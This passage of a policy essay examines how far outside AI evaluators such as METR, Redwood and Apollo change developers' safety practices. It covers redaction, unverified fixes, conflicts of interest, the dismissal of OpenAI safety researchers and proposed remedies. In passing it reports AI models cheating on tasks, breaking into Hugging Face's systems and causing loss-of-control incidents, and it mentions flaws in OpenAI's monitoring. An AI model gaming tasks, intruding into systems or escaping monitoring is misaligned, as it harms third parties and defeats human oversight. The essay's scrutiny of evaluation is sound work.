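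Shlegeris calls this way of working "evidence-laundering", a term he doesn't intend as an insult, because it turns private evidence into conclusions that others can use. An evaluator's conclusion about risk can be useful in that form if readers trust the evaluator. Claims about influence are harder to support this way, because they depend on matching a particular finding to a particular change. If the developer removes the finding, readers can't make that match and can't see a real contribution. This happened on a small scale when OpenAI had METR delete its comparison of drafts from the gpt-oss review.

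Redaction can also protect a developer that did not act on an evaluator's findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers internal models at four companies, each of which received a private report and approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Shlegeris describes the public version as deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies. This difficulty probably made the companies more willing to share information, but it also prevents readers from finding out which of them acted on their private reports.

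### Fixes that both sides want to announce

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw from the July exercise that affected its products' safeguards. It said publicly that the findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system". Both statements may well be true, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. OpenAI was also already expanding the monitoring system while they were testing it, so some of the flaws might have disappeared anyway.

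As with the two companies' accounts of government testing, both sides gain from an announcement like this, and nobody with inside knowledge has a motive to correct an exaggeration. This inflates the apparent influence of intermediaries more reliably than anything else described here. METR and Redwood deserve credit for mentioning both the lack of verification and the expansion, since most readers would not have known to ask about them.

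AI developers now have more to gain from looking well supervised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI at about the time of the November agreements, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI also presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. A company defending itself in court would benefit greatly from showing that independent experts had examined its systems and that it had done what they asked.

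Examiners with something to sell have a further reason to advertise fixes. If Goodfire's tools help OpenAI repair a training run, Goodfire can cite the repair when selling to other developers. But a contractor who debugs a model alongside the engineers may change more than an evaluator who sends a report, and outsiders will seldom hear about it because the findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's influence could easily be larger than Apollo's and harder to document.

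### When people and ideas change sides

The AEF-1 standard asks whether anyone working on an evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left a developer, people who used to consult for one, and people who are about to join one. The examples come from well-known evaluations:

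- One of METR's evaluators on the study of Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others, had recently left OpenAI.
- A co-author of a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and appears among the contributors to that model's system card.

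Scientific journals are usually stricter. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Some contact between evaluators and developers is unavoidable in a field this small. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably dealt with the companies before.

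Staff moves between developers and evaluators can distort attribution even when they don't cause bias. A former OpenAI engineer working at an evaluator may know which repairs OpenAI tends to accept, or was already considering, and recommend those. The evaluator then gets credit for changes that were coming anyway. Someone who moves from an evaluator to a developer may build what they would once have recommended from outside. The evaluator trained that person and shaped the idea, but the developer's records will show only an internal project.

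A developer may credit an outside evaluator with a change that its own staff designed. For example, a safety team that has wanted a better filter for a year may show management the evaluator's report because an outsider is harder to dismiss. If the report settles the argument, the evaluator has contributed to the change, but less than the developer's thanks suggest.

A developer may also absorb an outsider's idea into its own approach. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced terms that met much of this proposal. The timing is weak evidence that the proposal led to the terms, since the two were already negotiating. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. That could be because METR bargained well, because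 Anthropic wanted to avoid more stories like the one Reuters had published that week, or because Anthropic was keeping a promise it had made in September. Anthropic presents the result as its own approach to working with evaluators.

Developers also influence evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives evaluators advice on method and asks them to run at least a baseline test of OpenAI's models through Codex, its own agent software. This is sensible in that a model tested with poor tools will seem less capable than it is. Some of the advice draws openly on evaluators' work. For instance, METR's estimate of the length of task GPT-5.4 could manage fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR removed successes obtained by cheating, and OpenAI now recommends that reports explain such adjustments. If another evaluator uncovers a danger by following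 the playbook, METR and OpenAI will both have contributed, but the evaluator's report will probably not mention either of them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of the evidence about intermediaries' influence has to come from developers' staff. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records for that investigation.

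Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that the only reason for his firing was how he communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

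OpenAI rejects this account. It said on X that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story published by KJZZ. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations the three had made in an open letter and would keep working with outside evaluators.

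Outsiders can't judge between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published what the three are supposed to have done. Balesni invited the company to put its concerns in writing. One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later.

The evidence suffers on either account. If the researchers are right, talking to evaluators can cost an employee their job. If OpenAI is right, three experienced people broke a rule, and their colleagues still don't know exactly what it forbids. A cautious engineer would tell METR less, including about which of its findings led to changes and which the company ignored. That hides both successes and failures, though the failures are probably more dangerous to talk about.

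### Do evaluators serve the developers?

Some critics go beyond particular conflicts of interest and argue that evaluators do more for developers than for the public. Many of these critics want governments to stop the development of the most powerful systems. Their argument has four premises:

1. Evaluators depend on developers for access, and share their funders, social circles and career prospects.
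2. People in that position criticise developers less than they should.
3. The public and politicians take the presence of evaluators as a sign that somebody has the risks under control.
4. This reassurance reduces the pressure for binding rules, and puts the burden on outsiders to prove a system dangerous when the developer ought to prove it safe.

If all four hold, an evaluator could bring about dozens of small fixes and still leave the world worse off.

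The first premise is largely true, and METR's own disclosures support it. Evaluators can answer it by pointing to unpaid work. METR takes no money from developers, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on them for the access it needs for most of its work.

Evaluators sometimes disagree with developers publicly. METR wrote in November that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. These examples don't rule out that evaluators criticise developers too little, since nobody outside knows what they left out.

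The most persuasive reply would be findings that hurt a developer. METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, shortly before the company's planned stock market listing and while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, which carries the Associated Press report, presents this contrast as the main story. The contrast was awkward for Anthropic, but investors may like a company whose products improve twice as fast, so it is hard to say whether the finding hurt the company on balance. The Hugging Face investigation is a clearer example because, by Korbak's account, METR revealed the scale of the incident, and no developer wants its worst security failure to look bigger.

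These cases give readers a reason to put more weight on criticism from an evaluator that depends on the developer than on its silence. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of a serious problem, and that such an evaluator would publish criticism 40% of the time if the problem existed and 2% of the time if it didn't. Criticism would then raise the probability of a problem to 95%, but silence would lower it only to 38%. If the evaluator were free enough to publish criticism 90% of the time when a problem existed, its silence would lower the probability to 9%.

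The third premise depends more on how people read evaluators' work than on what evaluators write. METR has tried to keep people from reading too much into its work, most clearly when it denied having audited GPT-4 and Claude. The developers have less reason to discourage such readings. Nobody has measured how much confidence the public draws from outside testing, so the premise is plausible but untested.

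The fourth premise has weakened with time. When critics first made the argument, they could say that no law required audits or set consequences for a bad result. But Illinois will require audits from 2028, and legislators could hardly have written such a law if nobody knew how to examine a developer. It's still possible that stricter laws would have come sooner without evaluators. An evaluation doesn't determine who bears the burden of proof. A government could require a developer to prove its system safe and then hire METR to check the proof.

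The critics are right that a list of fixes doesn't fully describe an evaluator's effect. If an evaluator's involvement lets a developer release a risky model with less opposition, that harm should be counted too. Current evidence isn't enough to determine how large that harm is or whether the fixes outweigh it.

### Remedies that would also improve attribution

Reformers usually propose ways to make evaluators more honest. Only some of these would also make it easier to establish which changes in developers' safety practice evaluators caused.

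Under pooled funding, several developers or a government would pay into a fund that pays the evaluators. When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it said that such a fund would be better than paying Accenture directly, and that it was paying directly because no such fund exists. An evaluator paid from a pool would not fear losing a particular client's fees, and should be told less often that its findings are unwelcome. It would still need developers to give it access. It could also have a new reason to exaggerate its influence, because it would have to justify its grant to the fund, as evaluators supported by philanthropists must do now. The fund could counter this by paying evaluators for completing examinations instead of for the changes in safety practice they claim to have caused.

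**Assignment by a third party.** If someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, developers could no longer pick a lenient one. There are too few developers to learn much by assigning evaluators to them at random, but an independent body could randomly choose which safeguards are tested. Suppose a developer has 20 internal safeguards and the body draws 10 for outside testing this year. If the developer repairs serious weaknesses in 8 of those and in 3 of the other 10, the difference of 5 is a fair estimate of how many repairs the testing added, provided someone later checks all 20 in the same way. Findings from the tested safeguards might also prompt repairs to the others, which would make the estimate too low. No other remedy would show so directly what developers would have done without outside testing, but they would probably resist this one because it takes away their control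 over what is tested.

METR's right at Anthropic to comment on redactions is a large improvement on the July exercise at OpenAI. An evaluator should also always be free to publish how many serious findings it reported, how many the developer claims to have fixed, and how many of those fixes it has confirmed. That right would be the most valuable one for attribution, and because these numbers reveal no trade secrets, a developer could grant it and still redact every technical detail. Publishing the numbers would also expose findings that led to no changes, which almost all the motives described above tend to encourage people to conceal.

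Disclosing payments and ties can be simple, as Transluce's percentages show. AEF-1's disclosures could also cover the previous few years, as journals' do, and job offers. The standard could be stricter about competitors too. Bak-Coleman points out that it bars the examined developer from controlling an evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. The rules American cardiologists use when writing guidelines go further, barring experts with ties to a competing product from voting on the recommendations those ties affect. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to believe an evaluator that claims credit, but it gives them no new information about whether the claim is true.

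After Enron, Congress created a body to inspect financial auditors. Nobody does this job for AI. An inspector with access to both sides' confidential records could sample an evaluator's findings, look up what the developer had planned before it received them, and test whether the fixes work. This would establish whether the developer was going to make the changes anyway, which redactions and non-disclosure agreements now leave unclear. The inspector wouldn't have to publish anything sensitive beyond the totals. But one more organisation would hold the developers' secrets, and it would need staff who understand the systems. Most qualified people already work for a developer or an evaluator, so the inspector would need stricter rules on past employment than AEF-1 has.
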